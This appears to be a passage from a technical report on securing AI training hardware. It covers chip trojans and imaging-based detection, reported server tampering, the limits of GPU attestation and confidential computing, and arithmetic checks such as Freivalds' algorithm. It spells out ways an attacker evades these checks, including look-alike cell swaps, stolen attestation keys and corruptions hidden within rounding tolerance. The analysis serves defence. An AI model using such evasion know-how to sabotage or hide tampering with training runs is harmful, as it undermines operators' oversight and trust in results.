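$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{number of matching vias}}{\text{number of distinct vias in the two cells}}.$$

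Two cells with 12 matching vias out of 16 score 0.75, and cells with identical patterns score 1. On the 28 nm chip, five pairs of cells scored 1 despite having different functions. The 90 nm and 40 nm chips had one such pair each, and the 65 nm chip had none, though its closest pairs scored 0.97. Most of the look-alikes were logical opposites, such as an inverter, which flips a bit, and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged.

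The 2023 test changed cells at random, whereas a skilled attacker would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues designed trojans this way for a small processor, swapping two cells in a 28 nm version and three in a 65 nm version. The swaps gave every program the highest level of access to the machine. The team did not manufacture these chips. The trojans had no trigger, so a test of the access controls would have revealed them.

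Their scoring method also found all 24 replaced cells in the original test, including the three that the earlier software missed. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 136 to 30 on the 90 nm chip and from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip. They rose from 11 to 16 on the 40 nm chip and from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65 nm chip, where the software misidentified bright flaws in the images as vias. According to the paper's text, false alarms fell on three of the four chips, but its results table shows a decrease on only two.

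A chip designer can avoid the problem by leaving out the cells that look identical. When Dorschel and colleagues produced a version of the 28 nm processor without the nine cell types in the five identical pairs, its area increased by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. A foundry could still insert those cells, but they would no longer look like the cells they replaced.

Images of the lowest layer don't reveal some other alterations. A foundry can change how a transistor behaves by altering the impurities in the silicon, which ordinary electron-microscope images don't show. The ageing attack changes only the wiring to the adders, so it probably wouldn't show up either.

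### Inspecting a training chip

Training chips are far larger than the chips in these tests. The main die of an H100 measures about 814 mm². At the speed of the 28 nm test, imaging it would take

$$\frac{36 \text{ hours}}{0.962 \text{ mm}^2} \times 814 \text{ mm}^2 \approx 30{,}500 \text{ hours},$$

or about three and a half years with one microscope. Several microscopes could share the work, but the H100 also has much finer features, which would require more detailed images. Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to become more common as features shrink, although they tested only one 28 nm design and nothing newer.

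An inspector would also have to separate the HBM's stacked dies or remove them one by one. No published study seems to have tested this kind of inspection on stacked memory.

Puschner and colleagues had the design files because team member Moos had designed the chips. GPU makers keep their design files secret. A buyer could compare several GPUs with each other, but this wouldn't expose a trojan that was in all of them. Warnecke and colleagues add that an inspector who reconstructed the whole circuit from images would still have to recognise a malicious part in an unfamiliar design.

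Electron-microscope inspection also destroys the chip. X-rays can produce detailed three-dimensional images without cutting the chip open, but current methods need a synchrotron, a large research facility that generates intense X-ray beams. Infrared light can image a chip through its silicon, but in less detail.

### How many chips to inspect

Because inspection destroys chips, an operator can inspect only a sample. If a fraction $f$ of a large supply has a trojan and the operator picks $n$ chips at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is

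$$1 - (1 - f)^n.$$

| Fraction altered | 30 chips inspected | 300 chips inspected | 3,000 chips inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

If a fraction $f$ of chips has been altered, a random sample needs about $3/f$ chips to have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. If 0.01% are altered, that is 30,000 chips, more than the 16,384 GPUs in Meta's Llama 3 training job. At that rate, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs would contain only one or two altered chips.

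These figures assume that inspection always recognises an altered chip. If it does so with probability $d$, the formula becomes

$$1 - (1 - fd)^n.$$

Suppose $d$ is 50%, the detection rate for replaced cells in the original 28 nm test. With $f = 1\%$ and 300 chips, the chance of finding at least one altered chip then falls from 95% to 78%. If the attacker uses only cells that look identical, $d$ is zero and a larger sample doesn't help.

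A foundry's trojan would probably be in many chips, because the foundry uses the same masks (patterned plates that define the circuits) for a whole production run. This is practical with a programmable trojan, which the attacker can put in every chip but activate in only a few. The fraction of altered chips, $f$, is then close to 100%, and inspecting one chip may be enough to find the trojan if it is visible and the inspector has trustworthy design files. Sampling is much less useful against an attacker who replaces a few chips in transit to a particular customer.

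## Reported tampering with chips and servers in use

The US National Security Agency (NSA) has opened computer equipment on its way to particular buyers and altered it before delivery, so a targeted customer could receive a few tampered-with machines. The evidence for some other public reports of tampering is much weaker. In the table, "confirmed" means a recovered sample, an internal document or a government agency's finding supports the case. "Disputed" means the companies involved deny detailed claims and nobody has produced the hardware. "Alleged" means nobody has published evidence that outsiders can check.

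| Case | Grade | What the tampering did or would do |
|---|---|---|
| NSA interception of network equipment (disclosed in 2014) | Confirmed | Let the agency spy on the buyer |
| US trackers in AI server shipments (2025) | Alleged | Reveal where a server went |
| Spy chips on Supermicro boards (2018) | Disputed | Give outsiders access to the server |
| Attacks on server management controllers (2021 and 2025) | Confirmed | Give control of the server; in one case, erase its disks |
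| Backdoors in Nvidia's H20 (2025) | Alleged | Locate the chip or shut it down |
| fast16 malware (analysed in 2026) | Confirmed | Falsify physics simulations, through software alone |

### Equipment opened in transit

The evidence of NSA interception comes from documents that the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked and the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014. In an internal report from 2010, an NSA manager described how staff diverted shipments of routers and servers, installed surveillance implants, restored the factory packaging and sent the goods on. A photograph showed staff opening a Cisco box. The report is strong evidence because the manager was describing the agency's own work to colleagues. Cisco later began sending some equipment to addresses with no link to the buyer, so that an interceptor couldn't identify the buyer.

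In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might end up in China. Its unnamed sources said some trackers were in the packaging and others were inside the servers. These trackers don't affect the servers' calculations, but anyone who can open a server, hide a device in it and close it again could also rewrite firmware or replace a part.

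Export rules can create further opportunities for tampering. According to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), the US government requires Nvidia's H200 chips, which are assembled in Taiwan, to pass through the United States on their way to China so that it can collect a 25% tariff. Nobody has published evidence of tampering during that stop.

### The Supermicro boards

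In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives got factories to add tiny spy chips to motherboards made for Supermicro, a large US server company. It said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, and that the chips let attackers access the servers through their management controllers.

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's story in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials. An outside firm that Supermicro hired tested current and older boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected.

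In late 2018, the security researcher Trammell Hudson showed that the attack was technically possible by demonstrating a small implant that altered a Supermicro management controller's firmware as the controller loaded it. But his demonstration doesn't show that anyone put such chips in real products. If thousands of boards had carried them, someone outside the companies should have been able to present one, and nobody has in eight years. An attack on a handful of boards would be harder to rule out.

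A more recent Supermicro case concerns smuggling, not tampering. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a Supermicro co-founder was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

### Server management controllers

Attackers can exploit a server's management controller without adding a chip. The controller is a small computer on the motherboard with its own firmware and usually its own network connection, and it keeps running while the main processor is off. Administrators use it to restart a server, install firmware or load an operating system remotely.

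In December 2021, the Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported finding malware in the management controllers of HP servers. The malware, iLOBleed, repeatedly erased the servers' disks. It also blocked firmware updates while showing that they had succeeded, so an operator who relied on the displayed version number would have thought the controller was clean.

A second confirmed case involves MegaRAC, server management firmware that AMI makes and many server makers use. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC that let an attacker bypass the login. That June, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added it to its list of flaws that attackers have exploited. The agency didn't say who had exploited it or on which machines, so the listing doesn't show that anyone attacked an AI cluster.

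An attacker who controls this small computer can affect an accelerator mostly through the host. They could restart the server with an operating system of their choice, then read or edit training data, weights and checkpoints as an administrator could. They could also cut the power and, on many GPU servers, send the accelerators new firmware, though the accelerators should reject any that the manufacturer hasn't signed. The controller doesn't normally give direct access to the numbers in HBM, so changing a particular weight in the middle of a training step would still require control of the host's software or a flaw in the GPU.

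### China's questions about the H20

Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful version of the H100, to meet US limits on exports to China. On 31 July 2025, soon after Washington agreed to let sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the chip and submit documents. TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) quotes the regulator's two reasons: US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking its chips and shutting them down remotely.

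Neither reason is evidence about the H20 itself. The first concerns a proposal for future chips, and the regulator's statement describes no test or suspicious circuit. Điện tử Ứng dụng's *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc* reports that a social-media account linked to Chinese state television went further, claiming that hardware backdoors in the H20 could turn it off remotely. The account doesn't seem to have offered technical evidence either.

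Nvidia replied in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips contain none of these. Outsiders can't fully verify the denial because the design files are secret. Both sides also had motives besides security, since Nvidia wanted to keep its customers and China wanted to depend less on American chips.

The tracking claim may have a partial basis. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that modern GPUs can prove their identity with a cryptographic signature, and that a demonstration on H100s used this feature to check their location. But the check relies on software that answers an outside server, not on a hidden circuit, and it can't turn the chip off.

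China's later restrictions don't show whether Nvidia's chips contain a backdoor, since trade policy alone could explain them. In January 2026, China limited imports of the more powerful H200 to "special" circumstances such as university research. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) lists security, support for domestic chipmakers and bargaining over trade among the possible motives. By November, Beijing was still slow to approve purchases, and Nvidia has since said it has stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

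### The dispute over location verification

The American proposal that China's regulator cited is the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill. Its supporters want to know when a chip leaves the country its buyer declared. Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted by Transformer, says smugglers often import GPUs legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabel them and send them on to China, in shipments of a handful to 10,000. The shell companies that bought them then disappear. The US agency that enforces export controls has too few staff to follow every shipment.

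One way to check location is to measure how long a chip takes to answer. A trusted server at a known place sends a challenge, and the chip signs a reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after a time $t$, the chip's distance $d$ from the server is at most

$$d \le \frac{ct}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. Suppose the server is in Singapore and the reply takes 5 milliseconds. The chip must then be within 750 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive early. A slow reply proves little, though, because ordinary networks also cause delays, and a smuggler who extracted the chip's signing key could answer from a different machine near the server.

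Nvidia objects that a control built into the hardware is a weakness for every customer. In a 2025 post, it compares the idea to the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption chip from 1993 that gave the authorities a way to read messages. Researchers found flaws in the chip that could have allowed tampering. Nvidia also argues that a remote off switch would be a single point of failure that the owner couldn't remove.

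This is a strong argument against a remote off switch, since an attacker who stole the controlling key could stop many training runs at once. It is weaker against a function that only signs a reply, because that function doesn't need to be able to stop the chip or change its memory. It does still add code that outsiders can reach, and that code could contain a flaw.

Recent versions of the bill avoid much of the problem by leaving the method open. A July 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee (2025) would have accepted timed replies, on-site audits, or a US company's certification that all its chips were accounted for. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026 that didn't force companies to build in tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That version also let the Commerce Department waive some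 of the rules if they would harm American competitiveness.

The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, but The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed then agreed to include it in the final version. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

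Nvidia has meanwhile moved towards software tracking. It first offered its monitoring service, now called Fleet Intelligence, as an option for customers, and said at the time that its GPUs had no hardware tracking. The customer installs a program on each GPU server that reports the server's condition to an Nvidia portal. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the service already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and Nvidia will also inspect some sites in person. Nvidia hasn't said how it will penalise customers who refuse.

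This is consistent with Nvidia's rejection of hardwired controls, but less consistent with its earlier emphasis on features that users choose. It also carries a smaller version of the risk Nvidia described. If an attacker corrupted an update to the monitoring program, the update could reach many GPU servers.

### Malware that falsified calculations

The closest confirmed parallel to sabotage of a training run is fast16, malware from about 2005 that altered scientific calculations. It worked entirely in software, on ordinary Windows computers. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) gave the first public analysis in April 2026, and Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) then identified two of the programs the malware targeted, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions.

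Fast16 changed the programs' instructions as the computer read them from disk, so the files stayed the same. Symantec found it acted only during full simulations of high explosives, once the simulated material was as dense as uranium in an imploding nuclear weapon. It then reduced values such as the pressure, gradually at first. David Albright, a physicist quoted in Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, thinks engineers wouldn't have found an error of 1% to 5% unusual and would have blamed their own design.

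Two independent analyses of a recovered sample confirm what the code did, but who wrote it and whom it harmed have only been inferred. Albright believes the target was Iran's nuclear programme, and a mention of fast16 in leaked NSA tools suggests that the United States or an ally was responsible. Symantec says the effect on users remains unclear. The malware had separate instructions for up to ten software versions, and support for one older version was added after support for a newer one, possibly because the engineers distrusted their results and went back to the older program.

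Fast16 also spread to other computers on the same network. SentinelOne points out that repeating a calculation on a separate system would have exposed the sabotage, but a second infected computer would have given the same wrong answer. Recomputing a training run on a second set of accelerators is likewise a much weaker check if the same people manage both sets, or if both get their software and firmware from the same compromised source.

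### Sabotage of AI training

There appears to be no public case of someone deliberately corrupting an AI training run through its hardware. ByteDance did say in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a model's training, but it called reports of damage to a run on more than 8,000 GPUs greatly exaggerated. The intern reportedly used software, which fits the expectation that people with ordinary access to a training system have little need to attack its chips.

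A hardware attack could easily stay out of public view. An operator could mistake it for one of the accidental silent errors that already occur in large fleets. A company that did find sabotage might not want its customers to know. Fast16 was on VirusTotal, a public site for checking suspicious files, from 2017, but nobody published an explanation of it until 2026, more than 20 years after it was compiled.

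How much reassurance the silence should give depends on how likely an attack would be to become public. Let $p$ be the probability, before considering the lack of reports, that an attack has happened, and $r$ the probability that such an attack would have become public by now. Given that there are no reports, the probability of an attack falls to

$$\frac{p(1-r)}{1-pr}.$$

If $p$ is 10% and $r$ is 90%, the result is about 1%. If $r$ is only 20%, the result is about 8%, so the lack of reports hardly lowers the estimate from 10%. Nobody has measured $r$ for attacks on training hardware, but the history of fast16 suggests $r$ could be low for a careful attacker.

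## What hardware attestation can prove

Attestation lets a customer check which accelerator is in a machine, and which firmware it runs, without opening the machine or relying on the operator's word. The accelerator signs a report about itself with a secret key, and the customer compares the report with values the manufacturer has published. This section uses Nvidia's H100, from the Hopper generation, as its example. According to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, the procedure is identical for a single GPU of the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

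### From the secret key to the signed report

The procedure has six steps, which Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, describes from Nvidia's side and Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed from outside:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a private key, different for every H100, into fuses on the chip. It keeps the matching public key and says it destroys all other copies of the private one.
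2. When the GPU starts, permanent code on the chip checks Nvidia's signature on the first piece of firmware and refuses to run it if the signature is wrong. This is called secure boot. The GPU also records a hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if the firmware does. This is measured boot. Later stages go through similar checks before they run.
3. The GPU combines a secret from its fuses with the firmware measurements to produce a second key, the attestation key.
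4. The verifier (the program that checks the GPU for the customer) sends a nonce, a random number of at least 128 bits.
5. The GPU returns a report with the nonce and 64 measurement records, signed with the attestation key.
6. The verifier checks the signature and the certificates behind it, then compares the measurements with Nvidia's published reference values.

In the second step, each stage measures the next because altered firmware that measured itself could report the hash of the original version. The first stage has no earlier stage to measure it, so it must be code that nobody can change after manufacture. This code is called a root of trust.

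A record can also cover several components that load one after another. If the record holds $m$ and the next component is $x$, the new value is

$$m' = H(m \,\|\, H(x)),$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two values end to end. Malicious firmware that loads later can add to the record, but it can't feasibly find an addition that brings back the expected value.

The nonce stops an operator from saving a good report, altering the firmware and sending the old report again. Even with a trillion saved reports, the chance that one of them contains the right 128-bit nonce is about

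$$\frac{10^{12}}{2^{128}} \approx 3 \times 10^{-27}.$$

Five certificates connect the attestation key to Nvidia. The GPU's identity key signs the attestation key's certificate, and three higher certificates, ending with Nvidia's root certificate, authenticate the identity key. According to Gu and colleagues, the verifier replaces the root certificate it receives with its own copy, because a compromised driver could otherwise supply a false one. It also checks with an Nvidia service whether any of the certificates has been revoked.

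### What a valid report covers

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the statements that come out of this check. They can be grouped by the question they answer:

| Question | What the verified report states |
|---|---|
| Which device? | The GPU's model and its unique identifier |
| Which firmware? | The version numbers, and whether the measurements match Nvidia's reference values |
| Which settings? | Whether secure boot is on and whether debugging functions are enabled |
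| Is the report fresh? | Whether it contains the verifier's nonce |

Despite their name, the "driver" measurements in these reports don't cover the driver itself. They cover the GPU's stored firmware, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, according to an answer on Nvidia's developer forum in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* A user there had loaded a modified driver and found that verification still passed. The driver runs on the host's processor, so the customer needs separate attestation of that processor to check the driver.

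A failed check doesn't prove tampering either. Nvidia repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off a faulty HBM channel, which changes the fuses and therefore the measurements. Nvidia warned that some older driver versions did not recognise the repair and reported a mismatch on healthy cards.

The attestation report leaves out most of what matters for a training run. Its 64 records describe firmware and selected settings, not the contents of the H100's 80 GB of memory. Measuring the weights as well would not help much, because they change at every training step and nobody could publish the correct values in advance. The report also contains no multiplication results, so a GPU whose arithmetic units make occasional mistakes will pass as long as its firmware and settings are correct.

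The attestation report also doesn't show that the circuits match Nvidia's design. Manufacturers' checks should expose a counterfeit GPU or altered GPU firmware, but they would miss an extra component on the board if it didn't change the measured firmware and settings. Nertney's claim is therefore too broad when he writes that these checks let a customer be confident that any meaningful modification during shipping would leave a detectable sign.

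### Keeping the operator out after the check

Attestation describes the GPU at one moment. Confidential computing is meant to protect the work that follows, even from the machine's operator. The customer's program runs in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a part of the machine that the operator's software can't read or change. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains that this lets one company run the chip, another secure it, and the customer control the data.

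A GPU enclave depends on a second enclave in the CPU. The customer's program runs in a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the CPU encrypts using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The GPU driver inside this virtual machine agrees on encryption keys with the GPU. Without these keys to link the attestation report to the customer's program, the report would show that a genuine GPU had responded, but not that the program was using that GPU.

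Data passing between the processor and the GPU is encrypted and carries an authentication code, so the GPU rejects anything altered on the way. In this mode, the H100 also blocks the routes a server's management controller could use to reach customer data, according to Nertney. Gu and colleagues tested another barrier, which hides the GPU's control registers from the host. Of about 4.2 million reads, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned errors, and 1,042 returned nonzero values. Nvidia has not published what most of the registers do.

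Data is unencrypted inside the GPU while the chip works on it. Nvidia relies on the difficulty of probing HBM inside the chip's package. Nvidia and the independent study treat sophisticated physical attacks of this kind as out of scope, along with attacks that only stop the job.

Training on several H100 GPUs together weakens their protection. Nvidia says its multi-GPU mode encrypts the connection to the CPU but, for speed, leaves traffic over NVLink, the direct link between GPUs, unencrypted. Someone with physical access to these links might therefore be able to alter gradients or weights without changing any GPU's attestation report. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes Blackwell systems that also encrypt NVLink traffic.

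Larger systems need many more reports. A talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) described the challenge of checking the dozens of GPUs, processors and switches in Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks as one system. Nvidia says Rubin has the first trusted execution environment to cover a whole rack, but each rack has only 72 GPUs. A job as large as Meta's Llama 3 run, which used 16,384 GPUs, would need at least 228 racks and the network between them. Nvidia has extended attestation to some of its switches and network cards, but their reports likewise cover identity, configuration and firmware, not the gradients passing through.

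### Which attacks would show up

| Attack | Would GPU attestation reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Altered GPU firmware | Usually |
| Old firmware with a known flaw | Yes, if the verifier rejects that version |
| Substituted GPU | Yes, if the customer checks the identifier as well as the model |
| Altered driver or training program | No, though processor attestation may |
| Extra part on the board | Generally no |
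| Bit flips in memory | No |
| Voltage or clock glitch during training | No |
| Hardware trojan | No |
| Backdoor triggered by the type of GPU | No |

Attestation is best at detecting altered firmware. To get such firmware accepted, an attacker needs either Nvidia's signing key or a flaw in the checks. But if the attacker exploits a bug in genuine firmware after it has started, the earlier measurements will still match the expected values. Repeating the check will expose the intrusion only if the attacker has changed something the GPU measures again.

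Rowhammer doesn't change the firmware, so a GPU that passed attestation at the start of a run could have its weights corrupted an hour later and still pass. Confidential computing makes one form of the attack harder because it keeps other customers' programs off the GPU.

A voltage glitch that corrupts a calculation leaves no trace in the attestation report, but one that permanently changes a measured fuse should produce a mismatch. A glitch during start-up could also disrupt the checks themselves. Nvidia says it added protection against induced faults in its Turing and Ampere generations, yet the mining card that a researcher unlocked by disturbing its voltage used an Ampere die. That attack shows that such protection can fail, although the card was not an H100 and the attack did not forge an attestation report.

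A trojan added at the foundry is in the chip before the chip receives its key, so the altered chip gets a genuine identity and certificate. The trojan also need not change any firmware hash. It might be designed to leak the key or falsify the measurements, although nobody appears to have demonstrated this on a GPU.

Möller and colleagues' backdoors work on genuine, unmodified GPUs, so hardware attestation can't detect them. The attestation report does identify the GPU type, so an auditor who tested a model on an H100 can check whether the operator is also running it on an H100. Attestation of the software could confirm that the settings match.

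### Weak points in the data paths

Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, examined six paths that carry data between an H100 and a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor. One path carries the driver's instructions for managing the GPU. The instructions were encrypted, but some of the bookkeeping data around them was not. Someone who controlled the host could follow the GPU's activity and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop instructions. Two other paths left some signals unprotected, including those that notify the driver when the GPU has finished erasing memory.

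Gu and colleagues did not use these weaknesses to alter a model or forge a report. The instructions in the first path set up the GPU and manage its resources, but don't perform the arithmetic of training. The sixth path matters more for training because it carries the weights, the data and the programs that do the arithmetic. They could not assess the security of this path because the software is closed, so they could only infer what ought to be encrypted. They reported all their findings to Nvidia. They tested only one H100 because their machine did not support confidential computing on several GPUs at once.

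### Stolen attestation keys

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to a server. According to The Hacker News (2025), they extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, including, in some cases, attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. TEE.fail works on the DDR5 memory used in current servers, whereas WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks published shortly before, worked only on the older DDR4.

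The stolen keys belong to the CPU, but they also undermine attestation of the GPU. Anyone with such a key can falsely attest that an ordinary virtual machine is confidential. The customer then cannot trust what that machine reports about the GPU, even if the GPU's own key is safe. The researchers showed that an attacker could run AI workloads without the promised protection. They did not demonstrate sabotage of a training run, but an operator who had removed the protection could read and edit weights as on any ordinary machine.

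Intel and AMD both published advisories, but SecurityWeek reports that they consider attacks requiring physical access to be outside what their products are meant to stop. Neither plans a fix, according to SC Media. According to Nertney's white paper, one goal for the H100 is to prevent devices attached to the PCIe or DDR memory connections from leaking data or code. Nvidia depends on the processor makers to meet this goal for DDR memory, and they don't promise protection against physical access.

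TEE.fail requires physical access to the server, so someone who only rents a virtual machine can't carry it out. A data-centre operator, a repair technician or someone who intercepts the server in transit could get that access, and confidential computing is supposed to protect tenants from the operator. A stolen key could be used until someone noticed the theft and revoked the key.

Other attacks on the processor enclaves don't need physical access. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies from 2022 to 2026 that found security flaws in the Intel and AMD systems. They say the vendors have to fix such flaws through timely updates. A customer should therefore check the processor's firmware version as carefully as the GPU's.

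### Trust in the manufacturer

Even if every key stays secret, the customer has to trust Nvidia at almost every step. Nvidia creates the identity keys and signs the firmware. According to its *Architecture Overview*, it also runs a remote verifier and the services that supply reference values and report revoked certificates. Nvidia's documentation labels using the remote verifier "Most Secure". That may be right for a customer who distrusts the data-centre operator, since the operator might interfere with a verifier on its own machines, but the remote verifier doesn't protect the customer against Nvidia itself.

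A customer can run a local verifier instead. It still needs Nvidia's reference values, and Nertney notes that a verifier cut off from the internet may miss a recent revocation. Using another company's service doesn't necessarily remove the dependence on Nvidia. Intel's service can check a processor and GPU together, but it verifies only the processor's evidence itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia. Intel's service returns no result if Nvidia's is unavailable.

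A matching hash shows that a GPU is running the firmware Nvidia approved. It does not show whether that firmware is safe, and much of the source code is secret. If Nvidia, or someone who had stolen its signing keys, approved malicious firmware and published the matching reference values, every check would succeed. Attestation could not have settled the Chinese regulator's questions about the H20, because any hidden function Nvidia had built into the chip or its firmware would have been part of the approved product.

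### Open designs and second opinions

Caliptra is a root of trust, a block of circuits and firmware that a manufacturer can build into a larger chip. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* says it is intended for data-centre processors, GPUs and TPUs. Like Nvidia's system, it gives the chip an identity, measures firmware as it loads and signs reports, but anyone can read its circuit design and firmware. CHIPS Alliance (2025) names AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as the founding companies. Version 2.1 added signatures designed to resist future quantum computers. It also added a way for a chip's owner to endorse the code it runs, which could reduce the manufacturer's control over what counts as approved firmware.

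Open design files don't guarantee that the finished chip matches them. Manufacturers turn the published circuit description into their own physical layouts, which they may keep secret, so someone imaging the silicon would still lack part of what a full comparison needs. Caliptra is also a small circuit, and outsiders could examine it as the part that signs the report while the multiplication circuits stayed secret. Microsoft puts the complete Caliptra system at 1,640,145 logic gates, or about 6.6 million transistors at four per gate, which is less than 0.01% of the 80 billion in an H100.

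Another approach is to have two independent roots of trust check the same thing. Some Nvidia systems already do this in part. Gu and colleagues describe a separate chip, made by Microchip, that checks the GPU's first updatable firmware before the GPU's own permanent code checks it again. An attacker who found a flaw in one check would still have to get past the other. But the two checks are only partly independent, because both accept firmware that Nvidia has signed, so an attacker with a stolen signing key could defeat both.

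OpenPRoT, an open firmware project for roots of trust that protect a whole server, addresses the problem that customers can become tied to one supplier because each product uses its own interfaces. Common interfaces would make it easier to replace a component they no longer trust. To provide an independent check, though, the second root would need its own keys and its own list of approved firmware, maintained by an organisation other than the GPU's manufacturer. That organisation would have to be able to read the firmware, because otherwise it could only copy the manufacturer's list.

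### Tamper-evident enclosures

Open designs don't stop someone from opening a server and attacking its memory. A tamper-evident enclosure would at least show that this had happened. It might have a seal with a random pattern that is hard to copy, and an inspector would photograph the pattern at installation and compare it later. A stronger enclosure could detect the intrusion and erase the server's attestation keys before an attacker reached them, so the server would fail its next check. Banks already keep cryptographic keys in small sealed modules that erase the keys when someone cuts into the case.

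GPU servers are much harder to seal than a small module because they need openings for power, cooling and network cables, and technicians have to repair them. A cluster of 16,384 GPUs with eight in each server has 2,048 servers. If each needed opening once a year, someone would have to break and replace a seal five or six times a day on average, and each repair would give a dishonest technician a chance to tamper with the hardware. A customer who regarded the operator as a possible attacker couldn't rely on the operator alone to apply and inspect the seals.

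An enclosure also protects only against physical tampering that happens after it is closed. It could make it much harder to physically steal a processor's keys, and could keep people away from the links between GPUs inside the server. A trojan already in a chip would still work inside the enclosure, and so would a program that an attacker runs remotely to flip bits.

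## Checking the arithmetic of a training run

An attestation report contains none of the numbers that a training run produces, so an auditor looking for a wrong number has to check the calculations. These checks work the same way whether a flipped bit, a voltage glitch or a hardware trojan caused the error. The checks that need the least compute cover one matrix product at a time, while the most thorough repeat the whole run.

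### Checking one matrix product

Suppose a chip has multiplied the matrices $A$ and $B$ and returned $C$. Freivalds' algorithm, which dates from the 1970s, tests the answer without repeating the multiplication. The checker picks a random vector $r$ and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. If $C = AB$, the two are equal in exact arithmetic. For example, take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}.$$

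The last entry of $C$ should be 50. With $r = (1, 1)$, $Br$ is $(11, 15)$ and $A(Br)$ is $(41, 93)$, but $Cr$ is $(41, 94)$, so the check detects the error. With $r = (1, 0)$, $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ are both $(19, 43)$, and the check misses the error because the zero removes the second column of $C$, which contains the wrong entry.

In general, let $D = AB - C$ and suppose $D$ has a nonzero entry in row $i$ and column $j$. For any fixed values of the other entries of $r$, at most one value of $r_j$ makes entry $i$ of $Dr$ zero. If each entry of $r$ is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, one check therefore misses a wrong product at most half the time, and $k$ independent checks all miss it with probability at most $2^{-k}$. With twenty checks, this probability is less than one in a million.

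Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices in the usual way takes $n^3$ multiplications, while each check takes $3n^2$. For $n = 4{,}096$, that is about 69 billion multiplications versus 50 million, so 20 checks add about 1.5% to the arithmetic. They would probably add a larger percentage to the running time, because the checker has to read three large matrices from memory and does fairly little arithmetic on them.

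Floating-point rounding makes the check less precise. Computing $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ involves adding numbers in different orders, so the results can differ slightly even when $C$ is correct, and the checker needs a tolerance. Suppose the entries of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix $C$ lie between 1 and 2 and the chip has rounded them to BF16, where numbers in that range are 1/128 apart. If $r$ consists of random 1s and −1s, the rounding errors in each row typically add up to about 0.14. The tolerance has to be larger than that, so an attacker could change one entry by 0.1, at least 5% of its value, and usually pass the check. Checking the 32-bit totals before the chip rounds them would allow a much smaller tolerance.

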